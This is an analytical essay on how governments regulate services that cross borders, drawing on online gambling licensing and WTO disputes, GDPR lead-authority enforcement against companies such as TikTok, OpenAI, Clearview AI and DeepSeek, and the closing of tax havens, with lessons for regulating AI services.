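Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, licensed many of the gambling sites that the United States was trying to exclude. In 2003 it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the WTO's agreement on services, each member lists the kinds of service that foreigners may sell to its residents, and the United States had listed "recreational services". American officials said they had never meant to include gambling, but the WTO's judges ruled that the listing covered it.

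The first panel ruled for Antigua in 2004. The WTO's Appellate Body narrowed the ruling in April 2005, accepting that a government may restrict remote gambling to protect public morals. It still faulted the American laws on a smaller point, because a federal statute on horse racing appeared to let American companies take remote bets across state lines, and the United States hadn't shown that its bans treated foreign companies equally. In 2007 another panel found that the United States had done nothing to fix this.

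The United States then said it would remove gambling from its list. WTO rules allow this if a country compensates the members affected. The United States agreed to give the European Union and several other members better access to other service markets, but it reached no agreement with Antigua.

Antigua asked an arbitrator for permission to withhold $3.4 billion a year in trade benefits from the United States, which proposed $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrator set the sum at $21 million a year, assuming that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horses to Antiguans. Because Antigua imports too few American services to retaliate in kind without hurting itself, the arbitrator let it suspend American intellectual property rights, such as copyright in films and software, up to that value (Wohl 2009, *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*).

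Antigua sought formal authorisation to retaliate in January 2013 but had still not used that remedy the following year, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2014). New (2017), in *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO*, reported that the United States by then owed about $200 million and had offered about $2 million. "Owed" is used loosely here, because the award limits how much Antigua may retaliate each year and the WTO can't make the United States pay. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists it as pending.

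The United States lost very little under trade law, mainly because the country that won the case was small. The European Union, whose companies had also lost American customers, got compensation without winning a case. The ruling was fairly lenient towards bans, so a government that forbids an AI service for moral reasons would be in a stronger position than the United States was, provided it also forbids domestic companies to sell the same service.

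### Licensing by the customer's location

Other countries chose to admit foreign gambling companies on certain conditions. Fiedler and Wilcke describe the companies' old legal argument that the server's location determines which law applies, and that a player in effect makes a virtual trip to the country where the site is. Governments increasingly reject this and apply the law of the customer's location, which the industry calls the point of consumption.

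Until 1 November 2014, a site licensed in Gibraltar, most of Europe or one of a few other approved places, such as Antigua, could advertise to British customers without a British licence. Since then, any company that serves or advertises to customers in Britain has needed a licence from Britain's Gambling Commission, wherever its offices and servers are. A month later Britain also began taxing online operators' profits from British customers at 15%, so moving to Gibraltar no longer saved a bookmaker tax on its British business.

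Gibraltar's gambling association challenged the licensing law in the High Court in London and lost. It also challenged the tax, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that Britain and Gibraltar counted as one member state under the rules on trade in services, so those rules did not protect the companies.

Many operators kept their Gibraltar offices and took British licences. A licence let them advertise, sponsor football teams and use ordinary banks. The Commission could revoke it, which gave the Commission power over companies whose staff and servers were abroad. In 2023, for example, businesses in the William Hill group agreed to pay £19.2 million for failures to protect customers and prevent money laundering.

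The threat is weaker when a company doesn't need British customers. TGP Europe, based in the Isle of Man, held a British licence that let Asian betting brands advertise on the shirts of English football clubs, whose matches have a huge audience in Asia. It gave up the licence in 2025 when the Commission fined it £3.3 million and demanded improvements.

Fiedler and Wilcke's data suggest that licensing can draw players away from unlicensed sites. In 2013, 99.74% of French poker players, 99.48% of Spanish ones and 73.16% of Italian ones used sites licensed in their own country. All three countries gave licences to private companies, including the market leader, PokerStars. In Sweden, only a state company could offer poker, and 34.24% of players used it. Canada's provincial monopolies had 4.33% of players.

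These figures cover only poker, and the researchers observed only about a tenth of the unlicensed market in France, Spain and Italy, so the figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. But the gap between the countries that license and those with monopolies is too wide to dismiss. PokerStars would probably have kept many of its French players if France had neither offered it a licence nor enforced a ban.

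For AI, this approach suits companies that sell something lawful and want to stay in the market. It does little against nudification services, because governments can't license a legal substitute for nude images of people who haven't consented.

### What the channelling rate measures

Gambling regulators judge a licensing system by its channelling rate, the share of gambling that goes to licensed sites. Unlicensed sites don't report their income to the regulator, so estimates depend on web traffic, surveys of players and consultants' models. Regulators' estimates from several European countries are hard to compare because they count different things:

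| Country | Licensed share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2024 | 85% | Money, in the part of the market open to competition |
| Germany, 2024 | About 75% | Money, online |
| Netherlands, first half of 2025 | About 50% | Money, online |
| Netherlands, first half of 2025 | Over 90% | Players, online |
| France, 2023 | 89% to 95% | Money, including lotteries and betting shops |

The two Dutch figures can both be right. Suppose 90 people spend €100 each at licensed sites and ten people spend €900 each at unlicensed ones. Licensed sites then have 90% of the players and 50% of the money. If heavy gamblers are most likely to come to harm, the lower figure is more useful. The French estimate looks high partly because it includes lottery tickets bought in shops, where illegal websites don't compete.

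A rising rate can also mislead. If licensed sites take €80 million and unlicensed ones take €20 million, the rate is 80%. If heavy advertising then raises the licensed sites' income to €180 million, the rate rises to 90%, even though nobody has stopped using an illegal site and people are losing more money overall.

Licensed companies benefit from low estimates of the share of gambling that takes place on licensed sites, because they can use them to argue for lower taxes and looser rules. A regulator looks more successful when the share is high. A study commissioned by German industry groups put Germany's share at about half in 2023, well below the regulator's figure. *Gambling industry black market warnings about illegal gambling* (Newall and Jonsson, 2026) describes how companies use the same warning about illegal sites to ask for different things. In Canada they want provinces to end state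 monopolies, in Britain they oppose new restrictions, and in Sweden they want to weaken restrictions that came with the 2019 licensing reform.

Newall and Jonsson question the warning's assumption that people who can't gamble legally will gamble illegally instead. Legal gambling might create customers for illegal sites. After New York legalised betting away from the racetrack in 1971, one policy paper estimated that the illegal market grew by 62% in three years. In Britain, many unlicensed sites advertise that they are "not on Gamstop", the national scheme through which nearly 500,000 people have asked licensed sites to refuse their bets. By one estimate, 84% of illegal gambling promotion in Britain uses this pitch.

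The New York figure doesn't establish that legal betting caused the growth, and the Gamstop advertising can support either side. People who signed up had usually gambled legally first, but a site that ignores Gamstop is also attractive because its licensed competitors must follow a protective rule. Newall and Jonsson accept that the question is open and call for state-by-state American data to settle it.

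### Curaçao's reform

Curaçao, a self-governing Caribbean island in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, gave master licences to a handful of private companies under a 1990s law. These companies sold sublicences to gambling sites around the world. The government didn't license the sites individually, so a cheated player often had to complain to a private company that earned fees from the site.

Foreign gambling regulators had objected for years without much result. Then, in 2020, Curaçao needed loans to get through the pandemic, and the Netherlands made gambling reform one of its conditions. A new law that took effect in December 2024 ended the sublicences and created a single public authority that licenses sites directly and checks who owns them.

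The Netherlands succeeded because Curaçao's government needed Dutch loans. The reform makes operators easier to identify, but a Curaçao licence still doesn't make a site legal in Louisiana or Germany. Some operators have also taken licences from Anjouan, an island in the Comoros off East Africa, which has no comparable need for Dutch loans.

### Malta's shielding law

Malta, by contrast, protected its companies. It licenses many of Europe's online casinos, some of which served players in Austria and Germany without a local licence. Players there sued to recover their losses, arguing that their contracts with the casinos were void, and courts in both countries often agreed. EU law normally requires the courts of one member state to enforce another's civil judgments, so a player who won a case in Vienna should have been able to collect the money in Malta.

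In June 2023 Malta added an article to its Gaming Act, often called Bill 55. It instructs Maltese courts to refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against a licensed company if the judgment conflicts with the legality of a gambling service that Maltese law permits. Malta relies on an exception in EU law for judgments that are manifestly contrary to a country's public policy. The European Commission doubts that the exception stretches this far and opened infringement proceedings in June 2025. (American politicians have proposed similar shields against foreign online safety rules.)

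Curaçao's old system made operators hard to supervise, but Malta's law blocks enforcement even when a court has identified the company and ruled against it. The players have a valid judgment, but the company's money is in Malta, where the courts won't help them collect.

An Austrian who lost money to a Maltese casino company that later became insolvent sued two of its directors personally. In January 2026 the Court of Justice held that the loss occurred where the player lived, so Austrian law would normally govern the claim. The court did not decide whether Malta's shield is lawful. Because the shield also covers a licensed company's officers, the ruling is most useful against directors who keep money outside Malta.

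## What happens when companies can choose their regulator? The case of data protection

Malta and Austria disagreed about which online casinos were legal, but all EU countries apply the same data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company therefore gains little by looking for a member state with weaker rules. It may still gain by choosing a favourable regulator, because national authorities enforce the GDPR and differ in speed, resources and severity.

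Since May 2018, the GDPR has limited what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law covers companies with an establishment in the EU, as well as companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

### The one-stop shop

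A company with users throughout the EU could in theory face a separate investigation in every member state over the same practice. The GDPR avoids this with a "one-stop shop", under which the authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment takes the lead. The main establishment is usually the European headquarters, and the company must really operate there, so a registered address alone isn't enough.

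The other authorities still have a say, as Pinsent Masons' *Core role of Irish regulator in EU data protection cases highlighted* explains. A disputed case goes through four steps:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities of other countries where the case affects people.
2. Those authorities can raise "relevant and reasoned" objections.
3. If the authorities can't agree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities are represented.
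4. The board's decision binds the lead authority, which then issues the final decision to the company.

An authority that isn't the lead can still handle a case that affects only people in its own country, take provisional measures in an emergency, or act if the lead authority declines the case. If a company has no EU establishment, it has no lead authority, and every national authority can act separately.

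Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the biggest cases. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* attributes this concentration to Irish corporate tax. Google and Facebook opened offices in Dublin years before the GDPR existed, so they can't have gone there to choose their regulator under the GDPR's one-stop shop.

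### TikTok's move to Ireland

According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Cross-border Complaints*, TikTok located its main establishment, or European headquarters, in Ireland in July 2020. The GDPR was already in effect, and authorities in other countries were already investigating the company. The Irish authority became the lead that December, once the other authorities were satisfied that the establishment was genuine. The Dutch and French authorities then concluded that they could no longer investigate and sent their files to the Irish authority.

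The Dutch authority kept one part of its case. TikTok had given Dutch children a privacy statement only in English, a breach that had already ended, and in July 2021 the authority fined the company €750,000 for it. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in the EDPB's *Dutch DPA* (2021) that this was the only issue the Dutch could still assess after the move to Ireland.

In September 2023 the Irish authority fined TikTok €345 million over its treatment of children's data, in a case that grew partly out of the Dutch findings, according to NL Times' *TikTok fined €345 million in data privacy case* (2023). The fine was 460 times the Dutch one, although it covered more breaches and users across the EU. TikTok complained that the criticised settings were three years old and that it had changed them before the Irish investigation began. If that is right, the fine may deter other companies,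 but it came too late to protect the children who had used those settings.

A later case about data transfers to China shows how little other authorities can do while they wait for the lead authority. In 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend the transfers unless it complied with the GDPR within six months. No other authority had objected to the draft decision. TikTok appealed, and the Irish High Court paused the suspension order. That December the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned users in *AP warns users* (2025) that TikTok was still sending their data to China, but the Irish authority was the one responsible for ordering TikTok to stop.

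The High Court upheld the findings against TikTok in June 2026 but told the Irish regulator to reconsider the suspension, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*. At the end of that month, the regulator had not decided whether to pursue new sanctions, Halpin reported for Reuters in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*.

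### Is Ireland too lenient?

In 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported on the first five years of enforcement and called Ireland the "bottleneck". According to The Irish Times, the report found that the board had overruled 75% of Irish decisions in EU-wide cases and demanded tougher action. Only one other country had been overruled in this way, and only once.

The percentage is based on few cases, since the board had by then settled fewer than ten disputes from all member states. "Overruled" also covers cases where the board accepted much of a draft and changed the rest. But some of the changes were large. In 2021 the Irish authority proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for poor transparency, and the fine after the board's decision was €225 million.

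These cases also show that the safeguard worked, because other authorities got a stricter result than Ireland wanted. But it depends on the lead authority producing a draft decision. If that authority takes years to finish an investigation, or settles a complaint informally, the board has nothing to correct.

The report's other main criticism concerned informal settlements. It found that the Irish authority had closed 83% of the cross-border complaints it received by "amicable resolution", in which the authority asks the company about the problem and proposes an outcome to the complainant. The authority's own earlier figures were similar. By 2022 it had concluded 634 of 969 cross-border cases, 544 of them amicably. The authority said this method was quicker and cheaper and served complainants' interests.

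That defence is convincing when someone wants a search engine to remove a link or a dating app to delete an account, but weaker when the complaint concerns a practice that affects many people. One Irish resident's complaint about Tinder counted as cross-border because it involved the app's general policies, according to a summary by the Data Protection Commission, which resolved it amicably. Such a settlement can satisfy one user without changing anything for the others, and it sets no precedent for them to cite.

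Ireland has since imposed much larger fines. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), they totalled about €4.5 billion by September 2026, but companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half of one percent. The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, uses a similar figure to argue that Ireland has in effect not enforced the GDPR against large American companies.

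A fine becomes payable only after an Irish court confirms it, and an appeal automatically suspends the duty to pay, as Irish Legal News' *High Court* notes. The low share therefore doesn't mean that the companies are defying the regulator. They have offices and money in Ireland, so they will probably have to pay if they lose. But a company that postpones a €500 million payment for four years and earns 4% a year on the money gains about €85 million, unless it has to pay interest on the fine.

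Some cases haven't even reached a fine. In 2018 a Facebook user complained that the company had refused access to personal data held in one of its data warehouses. In May 2026 Meta was still fighting a preliminary draft decision in that case, with a possible fine of up to €430 million, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026).

However, the Irish authority has sometimes acted quickly on AI. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later, with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the authority went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using European users' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the first time a lead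 authority had used such powers over AI. X's European company is in Dublin, so an Irish court could compel it to obey. A regulator in another member state would have had more trouble forcing X to comply.

Fines imposed by lead authorities outside Ireland can face problems too. In March 2026 a court in Luxembourg, where Amazon has its European headquarters, annulled a €746 million fine on the company. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but found that the regulator hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality.

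### Stronger powers for the board, and deadlines

Two changes since the 2023 report make it harder for a lead authority to hold up a case. The first came in January 2025, when the EU's General Court rejected the Irish authority's attempt to annul parts of three board decisions about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The board had ordered the authority to investigate questions it had left out and to draft new decisions. The authority argued that the board had no power to do this and was interfering with the authority's independence. The court held that other authorities may object that an investigation is too narrow, and that the board may then require a broader one. Without that power, a lead authority could keep a difficult question from reaching the board by not investigating it.

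The second change is a new EU regulation on procedure in cross-border cases, which applies from April 2027. It gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision in an ordinary case and up to 12 months more in a complex one. Under these limits, the Irish authority would have had to produce a draft on the 2018 Facebook complaint by about 2021. The deadlines do not cover court appeals, so companies may still take years to pay their fines.

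### OpenAI's change of regulator

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without an EU establishment, so any national authority could investigate it. Italy's authority, the Garante, acted first. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It conditionally suspended the ban in April. Within weeks, OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training, and an age check.

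OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, between the fault and the ban. The Irish authority recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training its models on personal data without a proper legal basis. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

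In March 2026 the Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal annulled the whole decision (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). The judge ruled only on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which was that the case belonged to Ireland by the time Italy decided it, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The Garante had tried to divide the case. It sent Ireland the continuing breaches and kept those it considered finished before February 2024, such as the failure to report the March 2023 fault. It argued that Ireland's lead role couldn't cover an offence that was already complete.

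The judge rejected this distinction, relying on the board's 2019 opinion. According to the opinion, when a company sets up its first EU establishment during a case, the case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The opinion isn't binding law, but she treated it as an authoritative guide. The Garante pointed out that the opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing breaches, but the judge replied that "mainly" doesn't mean "only". She added that under the Garante's approach a court would have to examine the breach before it could say which authority was entitled to investigate it.

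The Dutch authority had made the same distinction in 2021, when it fined TikTok for a breach that had ended and referred the rest of the case to the Irish authority. By the Rome judge's reasoning, that fine would also have been unlawful, because the Irish authority had become TikTok's lead authority seven months earlier. But the Rome ruling doesn't bind Dutch courts. It comes from a single judge in a court of first instance, and according to PPC Land the Garante could still take the case to Italy's supreme court.

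Data protection specialists Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at ChatGPT's launch. Ireland's authority over OpenAI comes from the company's Irish establishment, which did not exist at the time. If they are right, a company can create a coverage gap by changing regulators at the right moment, even though every authority involved applies the same law.

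The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), is less pessimistic about the result. It expects Ireland to take up the allegations, so the case would move to another regulator rather than end. The judge also listed circumstances in which another authority may act, including when the lead authority decides not to handle a case. If Ireland said it couldn't deal with the launch period, Italy might use that exception to try again. Nobody has tested this, and after several years a new fine would also have to meet any time limits.

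The sequence of dates doesn't prove that OpenAI went to Ireland to escape Italy's regulator. It incorporated its Irish subsidiary before the ban, and a company with millions of European users had ordinary reasons to open an office there. Pressure from regulators may have been one of its reasons, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. But the next company will know about the Rome ruling and can time its move accordingly.

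The other authorities that had opened investigations into ChatGPT, including the French, Spanish, Polish and several German ones, never published a final decision on its launch. Shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of one authority said its decision was ready and about to be published, but it had not appeared by March 2026.

### Clearview AI, a company with no European office

Clearview AI, an American company, has never needed to choose between European regulators. It collects photos of faces from the public internet and has built a searchable database of tens of billions of images. Police forces and security agencies pay to upload a picture and find others that match. Several authorities in Europe have fined it for collecting their residents' faces without a legal basis:

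| Country | Fine | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 |
| France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for not complying | 2022 and 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | 2024 |

Clearview's fines total about €100 million. The company didn't contest most of the decisions and hasn't paid the fines, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. Clearview has no establishment in the EU whose assets an authority could seize, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's fines.

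Access to the European market gives regulators little leverage over Clearview either, because the company doesn't need European customers and can collect Europeans' photos from the United States. European regulators can punish local users instead. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview. Such fines discourage other European police forces from becoming customers, but they don't remove Europeans' photos from the database.

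Britain is the only country where Clearview has appealed. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the UK's Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over the company. The dispute concerned two limits in the UK's own version of the GDPR, which it kept after leaving the EU. The law covers a foreign company only if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the UK or to monitoring their behaviour. It also excludes some activities that were outside the scope of EU law, and Clearview said this exclusion covered its work for foreign governments.

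The Upper Tribunal reversed that result in October 2025. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) interprets monitoring broadly. A company can monitor people by automatically collecting and sorting data for later profiling, even if no human is watching. The law can also cover a company whose processing relates to monitoring by its clients. The tribunal read the exclusion narrowly, as covering activities that member states had reserved for themselves. A private company can't rely on the exclusion merely because it sells to foreign police.

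Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it over three days in October 2026. Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, argued that a private contractor can't rely on its government customers' legal protection (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

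A win for the Commissioner would settle only whether British law applies. A lower tribunal would still have to decide whether Clearview broke it, and the Commissioner would then have to find a way to collect £7.5 million from a company in the United States. The ruling would matter more for foreign companies that collect data in the same way but, unlike Clearview, have offices or customers in Britain.

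In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some GDPR violations a crime, as PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* explains. Clearview has ignored the fines, but its managers may want to travel to Europe. The complaint can pressure them only if Austrian prosecutors take it up.

### DeepSeek and the app stores

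DeepSeek also has no EU establishment but has European users. When its chatbot became popular in January 2025, the Garante asked what it did with their data. The company answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The Cross-Border Data Forum reported in March 2026 that the ban was still in force.

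In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to make its transfers of data to China lawful or withdraw its app in Germany. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she used a procedure in the Digital Services Act to report the app to the Apple and Google app stores as illegal content. The two companies had to review the report but could reach their own conclusion. The procedure is useful because Apple and Google have far more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek does. But it also leaves two private companies to judge whether a foreign competitor is breaking data protection law.

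An app store can stop new downloads, but people can still use the service through a website. The measures against the app also don't cover copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models that a European company runs on its own servers. Those copies don't cause this particular harm, because a user's questions go to the European company instead of to China.

Christakis and Monga report that about a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately, and point out that it could use the Rome ruling too. If DeepSeek opened a genuine EU office, and a national authority recognised it a month before another authority issued a fine, neither that fine nor any other pending case could stand. The new office would also make DeepSeek easier to sanction, because its lead authority could act against the staff and assets there. The move would therefore make most sense for a company that wanted to stay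 in Europe and had more to fear from its past conduct than from future supervision.

A shared law prevents a member state from attracting these companies by making their conduct legal, but it doesn't give the lead authority more investigators or help Italy's regulator, the Garante, collect money in New York. Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models, so they can't choose their regulator. But the Commission would have the same difficulty as the Garante in collecting a fine from a company with no money in Europe.

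## What happens to the remaining tax havens when some are closed?

Clearview AI can ignore European fines because it keeps no money in Europe. People who hide savings from their tax office similarly rely on the limits of their government's power abroad. They put the money in a haven where banks don't report it and their own government can't send inspectors.

Holding money abroad is usually legal, but failing to declare the income from it is an offence. A haven counts as closed here once it reliably tells other governments who owns its accounts. Its banks stay open but are little use for hiding money. Governments have tried to close havens in several ways since 2009, and economists have measured the results more closely than anyone has for online gambling or AI services.

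### The 12-treaty rule

In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets many international tax standards, listed 42 havens that fell short. Within five days, all 42 had promised to comply. By the end of the year, havens had signed more than 300 treaties, and the G20 had declared the era of bank secrecy over.

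Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tested that claim with confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements. For 13 havens, the figures showed how much money residents of a given country held in the haven's banks, such as French residents' deposits in Swiss banks, in each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. Johannesen and Zucman compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that didn't.

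A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. Perhaps half of the deposits belonged to companies with no reason to fear the treaties, so the fall among tax evaders may have been nearer 22%. But owners did not bring significant amounts of money back to their home countries. The total in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, while money moved from some havens to others. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. When a country signed one more treaty, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2% in each haven that still had no treaty with it. The cybercrime convention similarly displaced network attacks towards countries outside it.

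One case became public after France and Switzerland agreed in August 2009 to exchange bank information. Over the next few months, someone taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts that held $160 million. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The money went back to France only after newspapers reported on the tapes.

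The 12-treaty rule made such moves easy because it counted treaties regardless of who the partners were. There are about 220 countries and territories, so a haven with 12 treaties could still keep secrets from most of the world. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, and these did not help the countries losing tax revenue.

The treaties were also weak because a government could request information only about a named person, and only if it already had documented grounds for suspicion. The United States made 894 requests between 2006 and 2010 under more than 80 treaties. One Swiss bank alone admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned a different one of those clients, the requests would have covered fewer than 5% of them.

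Johannesen and Zucman also looked at deposits between banks, which the treaties shouldn't affect, and found no change. This makes a general decline in the havens that signed treaties a less likely explanation for the result. It's still possible that some people left their money where it was and started declaring it. But in Switzerland, at least, the declared share of interest income rose no faster among residents of countries with a treaty than among others.

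### Why the last haven costs the most to close

*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models why closing havens one at a time might go badly. In the model, a high-tax country tries to close two havens by paying each to give up its business. The payments represent whatever pressure a government might really use. Havens charge savers a fee for secrecy, and savers use a haven if its fee is no higher than the tax at home.

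Suppose the country's residents have savings of 1 in total, and the tax takes 0.3 of whatever stays at home. (The model taxes the savings themselves to keep the sums short.) The savings fall into four parts:

- 0.6 never leaves the country.
- 0.1 is loyal to haven A, perhaps because of language or distance, and would go nowhere else abroad.
- 0.1 is loyal to haven B in the same way.
- 0.2 is mobile and goes to whichever haven is cheaper.

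Haven A can always charge its loyal customers the full 0.3 and earn 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. It could instead cut its fee to attract the mobile money, but haven B can do the same. A will never charge less than 0.1, because even if a fee of 0.1 won all the mobile money, A would earn 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.03, the same as from its loyal customers alone. Elsayyad and Konrad show that each haven varies its fee unpredictably between 0.1 and 0.3 and earns 0.03 on average, so competition leaves it with no extra profit from the mobile money.

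Now suppose the country pays A 0.03 to close. Haven B no longer has a competitor, so it can charge 0.3 to its own loyal customers and to all the mobile money. It earns 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.09, so closing B now costs at least 0.09, three times as much as before A closed.

The country can avoid this by offering to pay the havens only if both accept. Neither haven can then become the only one open by refusing. If B refuses, A stays open too and B still earns 0.03, so an offer of 0.03 to each is enough.

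| | Payment to A | Payment to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Joint offer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The difference in cost between a joint offer and a sequence of offers can decide whether closing the havens is worthwhile. Suppose the government values 1 of tax revenue as much as 1.5 in its residents' pockets, because raising the money through other taxes would do damage. It would then pay at most 0.08 to close both havens, which is enough for the joint offer but not for the sequence. Elsayyad and Konrad prove that whenever tax revenue is valuable enough for the country to keep its tax high, the sequence costs more than the country is willing to pay.

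Closing only one haven would be worse than leaving both open. Residents who had been paying low fees to two competing havens would pay high fees to the one that remained. The country would collect 0.03 in tax from haven A's former customers, but it would have spent the same amount on closing A.

The joint offer can also fail, because if A expects B to refuse, A's own answer makes no difference and it may refuse too. Elsayyad and Konrad suggest a very small payment to any haven that accepts when the other doesn't. If a country has to close havens one by one, they advise starting with the one that has the most loyal customers. With loyal savings of 0.15 in A and 0.05 in B, closing A first would cost 0.12 in total and closing B first about 0.14. They note that the treaties signed by 2010 mostly involved smaller havens.

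The effects of the 2009 treaties fit part of this model. Money moved to the havens that stayed outside the treaties, but Johannesen and Zucman measured deposits, not fees, so their study can't confirm that the remaining havens charged more.

The model also treats the fees savers pay to havens as a loss to the savers' home country, which makes sense for tax but not for most crime. If the last few hosts willing to serve nudification sites raised their prices, governments would welcome the increase. Partial closure may therefore help control harmful services even where it fails as tax policy, though it would still give the remaining hosts more reason to resist.

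### Automatic exchange

Governments came closer to the joint offer in 2013, when the G20 endorsed automatic exchange of bank information. The OECD published the rules, called the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), in 2014. It is a minimum standard that each participating country writes into its own law, and it works in three steps:

1. A bank or other financial institution identifies accounts belonging to residents of other participating countries. If the holder is a company that merely owns investments, the institution has to find out who controls it.
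2. Every year the institution reports the balance, interest, dividends and proceeds of sales to its own government.
3. That government sends the information to the account owner's home country.

Most countries, including Switzerland, began exchanging tax information in 2018, and the home country doesn't need to suspect anyone first to receive it. In *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, Parrinello (2026) counts 125 participating tax administrations in 2025, including those of the important offshore centres. The United States has not joined.

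The early results resembled those of 2009. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the CRS reduced foreigners' deposits in havens by 11.5%, and that the United States emerged as an attractive place for such deposits. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2020, reports that deposits held by residents of EU and OECD countries fell by $46 billion in the havens studied as those havens passed their CRS laws, and rose by $60 billion in the United States around the time the rules took effect.

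The data record only totals for each pair of countries, so they can't show whether the same money crossed the Atlantic. One German may have closed an account in Jersey while another opened one in Miami. The $60 billion is also larger than the $46 billion, so at least some of it must have come from elsewhere. The data in the earlier version stop in September 2017, before most countries had exchanged any information, so the study measures how people reacted to the prospect of reporting and provides little evidence about the effect of the reports themselves.

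### Denmark's missing wealth

The strongest evidence that the CRS works comes from Denmark. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) matched the reports that foreign banks send to the Danish tax authority, about 650,000 a year, with records of the whole population's income, wealth and cross-border bank transfers. They estimated that the offshore tax gap, the tax lost on undeclared wealth abroad, was about 70% smaller than it would have been without automatic exchange.

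Of every 100 kroner that would otherwise have stayed hidden abroad:

- about 40 came back to Denmark;
- about 20 stayed abroad, but the owners now declared them;
- about 10 were still undeclared but appeared in the banks' reports, so an audit could find them;
- about 30 remained hidden.

The 70% therefore includes 10 kroner on which the owners hadn't yet paid the tax. If we count only money that owners had brought home or declared, the gap shrank by about 60%, which is still a large effect.

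Boas and colleagues measured the returning money by comparing transfers to Danish residents from their own accounts in havens with transfers from third parties there, such as wages or fees. The two had moved together until 2012. After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others. Nearly all of the increase went to the richest 1%. When the money arrived, the recipients' known wealth rose by about the same amount, which suggests that the tax authority hadn't known about the money.

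Few people brought money home after the 2009 treaties, so something about the CRS made a difference. It covered far more havens, which left fewer places to move money to, and it made detection much more likely in each haven it covered. Both changes came at once, so it's impossible to tell from the Danish figures how much each contributed. In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, wider coverage alone would have an effect.

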